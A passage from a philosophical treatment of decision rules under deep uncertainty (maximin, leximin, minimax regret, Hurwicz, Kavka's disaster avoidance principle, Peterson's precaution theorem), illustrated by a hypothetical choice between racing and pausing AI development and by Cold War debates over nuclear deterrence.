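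That would be a serious fault if a tie always meant that two options were equally good. A tie is more sensibly read as meaning that the developer has found no reason to prefer either option, and slightly improving one may not provide a reason. Strict preferences under the protective criterion never form a cycle, so a finite list of options always contains at least one that no other option beats. Here there are two, racing and the verified halt. A developer with no probabilities seems right to reject the unilateral pause in favour of the halt, but the criterion gives the developer no way to choose between the halt and racing.

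### Looking for the right way to divide the states

Leximin would be easier to defend if there were a correct list of states. One suggestion is to separate two states only if one of the developer's options would lead to different outcomes in them. S2a and S2b would then be a single state, and leximin would favour Race. But suppose the developer gains a third option, racing with a test that catches deceptive systems but does nothing about mistaken goals. This option has different outcomes in S2a and S2b, so they become separate states, and leximin now ranks Pause above Race, even if the developer would never choose the new option.

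Gustafsson therefore considers separating two states if any possible option, available or not, would have different outcomes in them. The number of states would then no longer depend on which options are available, but he concedes that it would probably become enormous. There are many ways for alignment to fail, and for almost any two of them one can imagine a test that would catch only one. Pandemics can be divided in the same way, since a vaccine stockpile might save people from an engineered influenza but not from an engineered smallpox. To use leximin, the developer would have to decide whether there are more ways for training to go wrong than for a pandemic to start. Either list could probably go on forever, and its length would have little to do with the size of the danger.

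Counting states is meaningful if they are about equally likely. But anyone who can divide them that way has probabilities, and could use those to compare the dangers directly.

### Whether the tie-break is still precautionary

Leximin is as cautious as maximin in one respect. Better outcomes count only when the worst ones are equally bad, so no gain in prosperity can compensate for an extra catastrophic state. When two plans fail in exactly the same states, it would be perverse not to choose the one that does better in the others.

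Race and Pause fail in different states but in the same number of them, and that number depends on how the states are listed. The choice between them determines whether everyone survives in S2 and whether everyone survives in S4. Leximin treats these two differences as equal and then compares Race's 90 with Pause's 70. The 90 reflects the harm that the pandemic does before AI stops it, and the 70 reflects the loss from an unnecessary delay. If the pandemic did more harm, so that Race scored 65 in S4, leximin would favour Pause. The developer's choice between risking takeover and risking extinction would therefore depend on how bad a pandemic would be if humanity survived it.

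Rawls's reasons for using maximin do not support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains that his third condition implies only one option is acceptable. Neither option in the example table is acceptable. If the developer races because 90 is more than 70, it is pursuing the better of two good outcomes while still exposed to a takeover in S2 and S3.

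## Minimax regret and other rules that still rank the options

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, compares each outcome with what else the chooser could have had in the same state. An option's regret in a state is the best score available there minus the option's own score. If u(a, s) is again the score of option a in state s, its regret is

r(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s).

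The chooser finds each option's largest regret and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the example table, the best available scores are 100 in S1, 80 in S2, 0 in S3 and 90 in S4, so the regrets are as follows.

| Option | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Pause | 30 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

By this rule the developer should race.

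Regret here is only the difference between two scores, and nobody has to feel it. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, preferred to call it "loss", because "regret" seemed to him charged with emotion and wrongly suggests that the chooser will find out about the mistake. If the developer pauses in S4, nobody survives to find out. This also makes it hard to apply the reading in *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), where worst-case regret is the most compensation a policymaker may have to pay.

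S3 forced a tie under maximin, but it doesn't affect minimax regret, because both options have a regret of 0 there. Savage illustrates this with a coin-guessing game in which the player also pays a tax or receives a bonus, depending on which coins are on the table. The player's guess can't change the tax or the bonus, so neither affects the regret. Trivial differences within S3 no longer decide the ranking either. If the pause wasted some money before the rival's takeover and scored −1, its regret in S3 would be 1, far below the 90 in S4. Splitting S2 into two identical columns only repeats a pair of regrets, so the ranking doesn't reverse as it did under leximin.

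### Comparing the good futures forgone

If the delay does less harm than the table assumes, so that Pause scores 95 in S2 instead of 80, Race's largest regret rises to 95 while Pause's stays at 90. Under minimax regret, the developer should now pause, even though the same cells of the table end in catastrophe as before.

Race's regret in S2 is the score of safe AI after a delay minus the score of a takeover. Pause's regret in S4 is the score of a world where AI stops the pandemic minus the score of extinction. When both catastrophes have the same score, the comparison depends only on the scores of the two good futures. Even if every catastrophe scored −1,000, the largest regrets would be 1,080 for Race and 1,090 for Pause, and Race would still win by the same 10 points.

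Under minimax regret, the choice can depend on how far apart the catastrophes' scores are. Suppose a takeover scores 0. If extinction by pandemic scores 5, the largest regret is 80 for Race and 85 for Pause, so the developer should race. If extinction scores 20, the largest regrets are 80 and 70, so the developer should pause. Minimax regret therefore needs cardinal scores, meaning scores whose differences have a definite size, while maximin and leximin need only a ranking of the catastrophes.

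Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give an even simpler case. One option scores 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the other scores 1 and 10. Minimax regret picks the first option, because its largest regret is 1 and the second's is 10. If the 10 becomes 19.5, the second option's largest regret falls to 0.5 and minimax regret picks it instead, although the order of the four outcomes is the same. Maximin picks the second option both times. People may be able to say roughly how much better one medical result is than another, but it is much harder to say whether the gap between a takeover and extinction is 5 points or 20 on a scale that also measures the harm from delay.

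An option can also have a large regret without causing a catastrophe. If an unnecessary pause caused so much stagnation that Pause scored only 5 in S1, its regret there would be 95. That would exceed Race's regret of 80 in S2, even though everyone survives the stagnation and racing in S2 leads to a takeover. So minimax regret guards against all large mistakes, including excessive caution. Someone who thinks precaution means avoiding catastrophe first would not call minimax regret precautionary.

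### Adding a longer pause

With the original scores for the other options unchanged, the developer could also have the option of a longer pause. The extra time would make the AI in S2 even better but further lower the score in S1, where no pause was needed.

| Option | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| Pause | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Longer pause | 40 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

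The best available score in S2 is now 95, so Race's regret there rises from 80 to 95. Pause's largest regret is still 90, in S4. Pause therefore beats Race, although Race beat Pause when they were the only options and neither option's scores have changed. The longer pause ties with Pause. If its score in S1 fell to 5, its largest regret would be 95, and the developer would have to choose Pause over Race because the longer pause was available, even though the developer would reject the longer pause itself.

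In 1954, Herman Chernoff considered it a very serious objection to minimax regret that the presence of an undesirable option can affect the choice among the others. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes the passage and points out that Chernoff reported a feeling and gave no argument for it. However, this dependence also has a formal drawback. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player for whom three actions tie until one becomes unavailable, after which one of the remaining two is better, so no single ranking of the actions can represent the player's choices.

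Savage agreed that it would be absurd for a customer to switch from chicken to duck because the butcher also has geese. But he saw minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say which option is best, and he denied that anyone thought it identified the best one. He thought that anyone who ranks options consistently and ignores states in which the options do equally well is in practice already using personal probabilities.

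He also suggested reading the states as the differing opinions held within a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken, he says, could understandably compromise on duck after learning that goose was available. A government whose advisers disagree about AI might behave similarly. Once a longer pause is possible, the adviser who is certain of S2 has more to lose from racing, and the group may give way to that adviser. Savage admitted that the group version of his rule is "flagrantly undemocratic" because it ignores how many people hold each opinion, so one adviser convinced of S4 would count as much as twenty convinced of S2.

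Other defenders say that consistency across menus has no value in itself. Manski reports that Amartya Sen wanted to judge such conditions by the context of the decision. Manski himself asks whether violating consistency makes anyone worse off, and answers that when minimax regret picks a single option, no other option dominates it. This is true but doesn't help the developer much, because neither Race nor Pause is dominated. Both verdicts therefore pass Manski's test, which gives no reason to trust one menu over the other.

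A better defence is that only some added options can change the ranking. Puppe and Schlag show that an added option has no effect if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well. The longer pause changes the ranking because it is the best option in S2. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which people change their choice after seeing an option that is plainly inferior to another.

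That immunity still leaves plenty of room for lobbying. A campaigner who wanted the ordinary pause could get it chosen by proposing a longer one. An opponent could then propose a faster race that scored 99 in S4, which would raise Pause's largest regret to 99 and put Race back ahead of it. Each side would have to show that its proposal was available, which is often disputed with AI. For example, a developer that announces a ten-year pause may not be able to keep to it.

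In Puppe and Schlag's theorem, maximin and minimax regret share six conditions, including a cautious one on which a random mixture of two equally ranked options is at least as good as either. Provided that the possible scores in different states overlap enough, maximin is the only rule that meets these six and whose ranking also stays the same when any option is added or when a risk that is the same in every state is mixed in. Minimax regret is the only one that meets the six and whose ranking stays the same when an option that is never uniquely best is added or when any risk that is the same for every option is mixed in. A rule that disregards S3 gives up full consistency across menus, among other things.

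### Tests and coin tosses

Savage preferred regret mainly because maximin can make evidence useless. He imagines someone who suspects a ladder is defective. Throwing it away loses 1 point, while using it gains 1 point if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Maximin requires throwing the ladder away whatever tests suggest, because no other plan limits the loss to 1 point if the ladder is defective.

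Something similar happens in the example table. Suppose the developer had a test that was right about its system 90% of the time, and raced only if the system passed. In S1 it would race nine times out of ten and pause otherwise, for an average score of 97 and a regret of 3. By the same calculation, its regret would be 8 in S2, 0 in S3 and 9 in S4. Its largest regret would therefore be 9, down from 80. Maximin still ranks this plan equal to racing untested, because every plan scores 0 in S3.

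Savage thought minimax regret was most acceptable when easy observations like this made the largest regret small compared with those of other serious options. If Barnett and Scher are right that developers have little understanding of these systems, the developer has no such test yet and must choose between regrets of 80 and 90. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, also gives an example where minimax regret is excessively pessimistic and maximin is not. Savage himself had lost faith in minimax rules by 1971, when he listed them among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

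Savage also let the chooser randomise. If the developer raced with probability 9/17 (about 53%), its average regret would be about 42 in both S2 and S4, roughly half the maximum regret of either option alone. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes a related case for diversifying. A planner unsure which of two treatments is better can give one to some patients and the other to the rest, so that a mistake harms only part of the population. This is sensible for patients, but a developer that randomises still exposes everyone to the danger of whichever option is drawn.

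### Weighing the best case against the worst

The Hurwicz criterion combines an option's best and worst scores. The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best case and gives the rest to the worst:

H(a) = α × (best score of a) + (1 − α) × (worst score of a).

With α = 0 this is maximin, and with α = 1 it is maximax. In the example table, Race scores 100α and Pause scores 80α, so Race ranks first for any positive α. Race's 100 comes from S1, where neither option leads to a catastrophe. Race would still rank first if Pause's score in S2 were raised to 95 or if the longer pause were added.

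The weight matters only if the worst scores differ. Suppose racing brings the takeover in S3 forward by a year and scores −1 there. Maximin then favours Pause, but under the Hurwicz criterion Race wins if 100α − (1 − α) is more than 80α, which holds when α is above 1/21, or about 5%. The criterion assumes that the chooser has a definite degree of optimism, but the table doesn't determine what it should be. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains that the weights could instead vary with the best and worst scores. A cautious developer could therefore put nearly all the weight on the worst case whenever that case was a catastrophe, but it would still have to race in the original table, where the worst scores are equal.

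A rule that ignores everything between the best and worst scores would tie a plan scoring 100, 0, 0 and 0 with Race, even though that plan lets the pandemic kill everyone in S4. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) avoids this by sorting each option's scores, as leximin does, and giving a weight to every position in the list. If all the weights are positive, the plan that fails in S4 ranks below Race.

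Race also beats Pause under this version, since its two worst scores equal Pause's and its two best are each 20 points higher. But after S2 is split, the lists have five positions, and Race has 0 in the third where Pause has 70. With weights w3, w4 and w5 on the last three positions, Pause wins if 70w3 is more than 10w4 + 20w5. So the generalised criterion fixes one fault but makes the ranking depend again on how the states are divided.

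### Treating the states as equally likely

If every position has the same weight, the generalised criterion averages the scores. This is the Laplace rule from the previous section, which gives every state equal probability. It favours Race by 47.5 to 37.5 in the original table and Pause by 46 to 38 after S2 is split. If S1, S2 and S4 have probabilities p1, p2 and p4, Race has the higher expected score when 30p1 + 90p4 is more than 80p2. Under the Laplace rule, splitting S2 raises p2 from 25% to 40% without any new evidence that pausing would prevent a takeover.

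The usual justification is the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probabilities if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, object that people choosing between climate models often do have such reasons. A list of models is also not a neutral list of possibilities. Manski describes how, in what climate scientists call "model democracy", a comparison includes the models of whichever teams chose to take part. An extra team with a similar model would shift the average, much as an extra way for alignment to fail shifts the developer's choice.

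The equal-probability rule gives no extra weight to worst cases. In the original table, scoring every catastrophe at −1,000 lowers both averages by 500 and leaves Race ahead by 10. After the split, Race has three catastrophic states and Pause has two, so the same change increases Pause's lead from 8 points to 208. The severity of a catastrophe therefore affects the choice only when one option has more catastrophic states than the other.

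Minimax regret can be much more cautious than this. Rennels and colleagues built 100 combinations of published assumptions about the economy, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, and found the best emissions policy for each. They then tested every policy against all 100 combinations. The policy whose largest regret was smallest ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy chosen by treating the combinations as equally likely did so nearly thirty years later.

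Minimax regret is precautionary about climate because too little action can lead to much greater regret than too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much led to a largest regret about fifteen times as high as emitting the same amount too little, mainly because warming might permanently slow economic growth. In the example table, the two largest regrets are much closer, at 80 and 90, and the larger one belongs to the pause.

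## Minimising the chance of any disaster

Apart from the equal-probability rule, none of the rules discussed so far takes account of how likely each option is to end in catastrophe. During the Cold War, some philosophers writing about nuclear weapons wanted a rule that did. They couldn't reliably estimate how likely each disaster was, but they thought they could say which was more likely.

### Kavka on deterrence and disarmament

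In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a superpower that must either keep threatening nuclear retaliation or give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. He thought deterrence was less likely to end in disaster than disarmament, but that the disaster it risked, nuclear war, was worse than domination by the rival superpower. He judged the two policies from a utilitarian standpoint, by their consequences for mankind.

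Kavka argued that neither expected utility nor maximin is plausible for a choice like this. Expected utility requires figures for how bad each disaster would be and how probable each policy makes it, and nobody has reliable ones. Maximin requires no figures, but it ignores the judgement that one disaster is more likely than the other. If war could happen only under deterrence, maximin would require disarmament even if disarmament made domination almost certain and the chance of war under deterrence were one in a billion. If war could happen under either policy, maximin would rank the two equally, as it does in the example table because of S3.

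Kavka called his alternative the Disaster Avoidance Principle. Jefferson McMahan quotes and disputes it in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986). The principle applies to choices between potential disasters under "two-dimensional uncertainty", where the chooser has no reliable numbers for the relevant utilities and probabilities but is confident about how they rank. It holds that in these cases "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Kavka also accepted that if war were highly probable under deterrence, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and keeping the disaster as small as possible would matter more.

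Kavka thought war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. He concluded that deterrence is permissible on utilitarian grounds because it offers the better chance of avoiding both. When he returned to the problem in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he compared disarmament only with minimum deterrence, which he considered far superior to what the superpowers were actually doing. He dealt separately with the objection that it is wrong to intend to kill millions of innocent people, even if one expects never to have to do it.

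McMahan found a gap in the reasoning. Either policy could lead to either disaster, so there are four probabilities, but Kavka's assumption compares only two of them. The conclusion would still follow if war after disarmament were also at least as likely as domination under deterrence. If it is less likely, ranking the probabilities may not be enough to tell which policy is less likely to lead to disaster, as two sets of invented figures show.

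| Policy | War (first set) | Domination (first set) | Either disaster (first set) | War (second set) | Domination (second set) | Either disaster (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 3% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Disarmament | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |

Both sets rank the four probabilities in the same order, from domination after disarmament as the most likely to war after disarmament as the least, but the first set favours deterrence and the second favours disarmament. McMahan thought the missing assumption might well be false, since supporters of deterrence themselves warned that quite small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviet Union force a surrender.

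### McMahan's case for disarmament

McMahan's own argument runs as follows.

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination (a) where future generations are concerned, (b) for people in the United States and in allied countries drawn into the war, and (c) for everyone else, including the Soviets.
2. Preventing nuclear war is therefore considerably more important than preventing Soviet domination.
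3. Deterrence will very probably prevent domination, but it has a significant probability of leading to nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
4. If the United States relied on non-nuclear defence instead, war would become less likely and domination more likely. The increase would not be significantly larger than the decrease.
5. The other bad effects of the change, together with the greater risk of domination, would not outweigh the reduced risk of war.
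6. One policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely and a significantly less bad one more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly larger than the decrease and that other bad effects do not tip the balance.
7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with non-nuclear defence is therefore better than the existing policy of deterrence.

Most of these premises concern the politics of the 1980s. For premise 3, McMahan cites weapons suited to a first strike, competition over new technology, false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and the mutual fear that deterrence requires. For premise 4, he argues that nuclear blackmail would be unlikely to benefit the Soviet Union, because it would provoke the United States and others to build nuclear weapons, and a large and hostile country would be nearly impossible to govern.

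The argument depends most on premise 1a. A nuclear war might end the human race, and McMahan thinks it matters far more that future generations exist than that they live free of Soviet rule. One objection is that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas people born under Soviet rule would suffer from it. McMahan answers with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations no one alive would have existed otherwise. If these people's lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. The case for sparing future people from Soviet rule therefore cannot rest mainly on their interests either, and McMahan thinks their existence matters more from an impersonal point of view.

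McMahan also argues that there is some moral reason to create happy people. It seems wrong to create a person whose life would be so miserable that it is worse than no life, because doing so harms that person. If so, creating a happy person should be a benefit. McMahan admits that this reason cannot fully explain why extinction would be bad, because it would make failing to settle a second planet just as bad if each meant the same number of missing lives. He adds that extinction would also end the development of human culture and rob the last generation's lives of much of their meaning.

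When McMahan wrote the essay in 1983, most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. He argued that premise 1a holds anyway, because a large war would greatly reduce the number of future people and make their lives worse. In a later note he said that research on nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke and dust, had made extinction look much more probable and so strengthened his case.

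### How much worse, and how much likelier

People had long argued about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. In 1958 the philosopher Bertrand Russell said he would choose communist rule over the end of humanity if those were the only options, much as the physicist Arthur Compton had said of Nazi rule. Sidney Hook replied that a free society should be ready to risk war rather than surrender, and Karl Jaspers thought that totalitarian rule could destroy everything that makes life worth living. McMahan objects that no real policy offers a straight choice between the two outcomes, and that the slogan leaves out other countries and future generations. He also disputes the appeal to liberty on Hook's side, arguing that a nuclear war would give no choice to people who would rather live under Soviet rule, while those who would rather die could still choose death after a Soviet takeover.

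Under Kavka's principle, Russell and Hook would make the same choice, as long as they agree on the probabilities and count both outcomes as disasters. This makes the principle useful when people cannot agree on which disaster is worse. But using it means ignoring how much worse one disaster is than the other, which is what premise 1a is meant to establish.

Suppose disarmament lowers the probability of war by x and raises the probability of domination by y. Kavka's principle favours disarmament if x is larger than y. If war is k times as bad as domination, weighing the two dangers by severity favours disarmament when kx is larger than y. In the first set of figures above, x is 2.5 percentage points and y is 4, so Kavka's principle favours deterrence, but weighing by severity favours disarmament if war is more than 1.6 times as bad as domination. McMahan would put the ratio much higher. He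 states premise 6 more cautiously than this formula, but he does say that the more important it is to prevent war, the larger the increase in the risk of domination one should accept.

No ratio helps if disarmament makes war more likely, and many defenders of deterrence believed that it would. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986), a review of a book by Anthony Kenny, Lackey complains that Kenny treats deterrence and disarmament as having different worst outcomes. Lackey points out that the main purpose of deterrence is to prevent nuclear war, so both policies should be judged by how well they prevent it. McMahan answers that the Soviet Union would have no defensive reason to attack a disarmed country, and that his premises concern large-scale war, not a few strikes meant to force a surrender. The size of the war matters too. In *Immoral Risks* (1985), Lackey recalls arguing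 in 1982 that a two-sided war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided war after American disarmament.

McMahan in turn concedes that if domination were almost certain after disarmament, it might be rational to keep the deterrent even if disarming reduced the risk of war by nearly as much as it raised the risk of domination, because deterrence would be the only policy with a real chance of avoiding both. He and Kavka were also closer than their conclusions suggest, because McMahan thought a small arsenal, just large enough to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either policy he compared.

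### Racing, pausing and the two probabilities that matter

In the example table, Race ends in catastrophe in S2 and S3, and Pause in S3 and S4. If p2, p3 and p4 are the probabilities of these states, the chance of catastrophe is p2 + p3 for Race and p3 + p4 for Pause. Since p3 is in both sums, Kavka's principle favours pausing exactly when S2 is more likely than S4. The developer has to judge whether pausing is more likely to lead to safe AI where racing would have led to a takeover, or to leave humanity without AI during a pandemic that only AI could stop.

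This avoids leximin's problem with dividing up the states. If the developer splits S2 into deceptive systems and mistaken goals, the probabilities of the two parts add up to p2, so the total stays the same.

The principle ignores S1, however. Suppose the probabilities of the four states are 90%, 3%, 5% and 2%. Pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe from 8% to 7%, so the principle favours it, although there is a 90% chance that the pause only delays a good future. With the scores in the table, racing has the higher expected utility by about 26 points. Pausing would do better only if every catastrophe scored below −2,640. The case for the safer option therefore depends on a judgement about how bad a catastrophe is compared with a delay. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, likewise argues that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision about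 climate change, but that knowing whether it is requires a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

The principle also needs a line between disasters and everything else. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses a definition from Peterson on which an outcome is catastrophic if its utility is at or below some threshold, so the slightest improvement can take an outcome out of the category. If an unnecessary pause led to stagnation and scored only 5 in S1, S1 would not count as a catastrophe with a threshold of 4. With a threshold of 5 it would, and pausing would have to prevent more catastrophes than S1 and S4 together would cause. Such sharp lines are one reason to be suspicious of precautionary rules. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* discusses proofs that some of these rules also conflict with other criteria of rational choice.

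A more practical difficulty is that the table leaves out the state that advocates of racing most need, in which the developer would succeed at racing speed but a careless rival would not. If we add this state as S5, the principle favours pausing only if p2 is larger than p4 + p5. Judging S2 likelier than S4 and likelier than S5 is then not enough, because S4 and S5 together may still be likelier than S2. McMahan's objection to Kavka applies here too, since a ranking of single probabilities may not determine how their sums rank.

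The limit Kavka set matters if S3 is very likely. Someone who thinks S3 is 90% likely expects a takeover whatever the developer does, and has more reason to ask which option would make the takeover less terrible than to compare a 94% chance of disaster with a 93% chance.

### Whether anyone can make the comparison for AI

Stefánsson distinguishes risks by how much we know about them. We can calculate with good confidence the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth. For a climate catastrophe, we may have only a comparison, such as that it is at least as likely as drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of ten. He suggests that we arguably lack even comparisons for the existential risk from AI. Experts will give a probability but readily accept that it is only a guess, and Stefánsson doubts that it would be prudent to base decisions on these guesses or on comparisons drawn from them.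 If he is right, Kavka's principle does not apply to AI.

That may be too pessimistic about S2 and S4, because one can break each into steps and look for evidence on every step. Engineers do this for nuclear reactors and space systems, and Hellman, a cryptographer who writes about nuclear risk, is surprised that American strategists have not seriously considered doing it for nuclear deterrence. He acknowledges that it would be harder. A cooling pump usually either works or fails, whereas crises, like races between AI developers, vary in severity and depend heavily on what people do.

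S4 is demanding, because a single pandemic has to begin during the pause and kill everyone before any developer that carried on has the AI to stop it. S2 is demanding too, because the pause has to be long enough to solve alignment while every rival stays behind. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved will also give S2 a low probability, because the pause would have little danger to remove. McMahan noticed an equivalent problem in his own argument, which was that disarmament could not make war much less likely if war was already very unlikely under deterrence.

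The answer also depends on the length of the pause, which the table does not specify. If the pandemic in S4 has a small probability h of arriving in any year, S4 has a probability of roughly h × t over a pause of t years, and more if the danger grows over time, as Bostrom expects. A longer pause makes S2 more likely by giving researchers more time to solve alignment, but less likely by giving rivals more time to catch up. So S2 could be more likely than S4 for a pause of one year and less likely for a pause of twenty.

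People can disagree about the size of both dangers and still agree on which is greater. If informed estimates ranged from 5% to 60% for S2 and from 0.1% to 2% for S4, Kavka's principle would favour pausing on all of them. If some estimates put S2 at 1%, the ranges would overlap and the developer could no longer be confident which danger was greater. On nuclear weapons, Lackey advised arguing at length that an opponent's probabilities are false rather than saying that nobody knows them. The dispute over S2 and S4 seems open to the same kind of argument.

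For cases where even comparisons are missing, Stefánsson mentions using maximin, putting off the decision, or choosing an option that can be revised later. Maximin leaves Race and Pause tied. Putting off the decision to build is hard to distinguish from Pause, which ends in extinction in S4.

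## Whether strict priority for avoiding catastrophe is coherent

Under Kavka's principle, no ordinary benefit can justify a higher chance of disaster. This is called lexical priority, after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter before their second. Some decision theorists argue that no coherent rule can give avoiding catastrophe this kind of priority, but there are several kinds of priority it could have.

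A developer that puts avoiding catastrophe above everything else could minimise the total chance of any catastrophe, and consider ordinary gains only when two options are equally safe. Or it could minimise the chance of the worst catastrophe before considering the next worst. Maximin instead compares options by their worst outcomes, however unlikely those are.

In the example table, these priorities can lead to three different answers. Suppose a takeover is slightly worse than extinction by pandemic, and the probabilities of S2 and S4 are 1% and 5%. Racing then gives the lower total chance of catastrophe, pausing gives the lower chance of a takeover, and the two options tie under maximin because S3 ends in a takeover either way.

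### Continuity

Strict priority for avoiding catastrophe violates continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory also called the Archimedean axiom. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity requires that a gamble between A and C is better than B if the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B if the chance of C is high enough. People accept something like this when they drive to a restaurant, taking a small risk of death for a slightly better dinner.

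Let A be the best future, B an ordinary future, and C a catastrophe. A developer that gives strict priority to avoiding catastrophe must choose B over any gamble between A and C, even if the chance of C is one in a trillion. This violates continuity, which requires that the gamble be better than B when the chance of C is small enough. If the developer gives the same priority to avoiding worse catastrophes over lesser ones, it must accept certain extinction to avoid a minute chance of something worse. Maximin violates continuity even when the stakes are trivial, since it requires refusing a near-certain million pounds if there is any chance of losing a penny.

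### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a theorem meant to show that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson 2007) restates it as a clash between four conditions. These include a weak form of precaution (if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, the act less likely to do so is better), dominance, and a complete and transitive ranking of the options.

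The remaining condition, which Peterson named after Archimedes, is that if a good outcome becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates this with a gamble that has equal chances of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 makes the gamble worse. Moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 then makes it as good as it was before.

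Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions, and concluded that we should abandon precaution except as a rule about belief. Under that rule, people assessing a new drug should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. This advice is harder to follow when both options are dangerous, because a false alarm about racing is a reason to pause, and pausing risks S4.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but disputes its premises. He objects first that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when nobody can write one. For example, nobody expected the gases used in refrigerators to damage the ozone layer. *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) reports Peterson's answer that the theorem depends only on whether more information would allow a ranking, not on what the chooser knows. Boyer-Kassem accepted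 this for likelihoods, but not for outcomes whose values are impossible to compare.

His second, more damaging objection is that people who believe in precaution reject the Archimedean condition from the start, because they think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can compensate for risking them. Such a person, he says, is only "inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintains that he can answer every objection. But a rule is not incoherent merely because it conflicts with a condition its supporters reject. The theorem counts against precaution only if there is independent reason to accept the trade-offs the condition requires.

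The third objection concerns a leaking nuclear reactor. One repair plan kills the team if one device explodes. A second plan kills them if any of several other devices explodes, each less likely to explode than the first. With invented figures, the first plan might have a 6% chance of killing them, while the second has four separate fatal states with a 3% chance each, or 12% in total. Peterson's condition compares only the most likely fatal state for each plan, 6% against 3%, so it favours the second plan, which is more dangerous. If the four states are merged into one, the condition favours the first plan instead, which is the same problem leximin had with S2.

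### Two catastrophes of unequal severity

Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the theorem to outcomes that people cannot compare, which Boyer-Kassem doubted anyone could do. Stewart assumes only that some options in any available set are acceptable, not that the chooser can rank them all. Two options can both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because the chooser cannot compare them. He also doesn't assume that the chooser has numerical probabilities, or can always say which of two events is likelier. His version avoids the reactor problem too, because it adds up all the states that lead to a given outcome before comparing likelihoods.

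Stewart's first theorem shows that a precautionary rule for choosing between two options conflicts with a condition called covariance. Under the rule, if one option is more likely to end in catastrophe, that option is unacceptable, and if both are equally likely to end in catastrophe, both are acceptable. Covariance captures the idea that it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose an option leads to a worse outcome in a more likely state and a better outcome in a less likely state. If another option is the same except that those two outcomes are swapped, covariance requires choosing that other option.

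Two invented plans show the conflict.

| Plan | All goes well (92%) | Likelier failure (6%) | Rarer failure (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good future | Lesser catastrophe | Worse catastrophe |
| B | Good future | Worse catastrophe | Lesser catastrophe |

Each plan has an 8% chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable under the rule's second clause. But A is the same as B with the two catastrophes swapped, so that the worse one occurs in the less likely state. Covariance therefore implies that only A is acceptable, which contradicts the second clause.

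Stewart's proof works the same way, except that it requires only the judgement that one failure is more likely than the other. It never uses the clause about unequal chances. The conflict comes entirely from the clause that treats the plans alike when their total chances of catastrophe are equal. Stewart concedes that a supporter of precaution might drop that clause and choose between such plans on other grounds.

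Kavka's principle conflicts with covariance only if it treats all equally safe options as equally good. Suppose instead that the developer minimises the total chance of catastrophe and breaks ties by expected utility, using scores that also reflect how bad each catastrophe is. If a swap moves a catastrophe into a less likely state and a good outcome into a likelier one, the total chance falls. If it only moves the worse of two catastrophes into the less likely state, as here, the total stays the same and the expected utility rises. The new option ranks higher in both cases, as covariance requires.

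The revised rule is consistent but still unattractive. If plan A had a 6.1% chance of the lesser catastrophe instead of 6%, its total chance of catastrophe would be 8.1%, and the developer would have to choose plan B. That choice would triple the chance of the worse catastrophe, from 2% to 6%, to reduce the total by 0.1 percentage points.

### Refusing every trade-off

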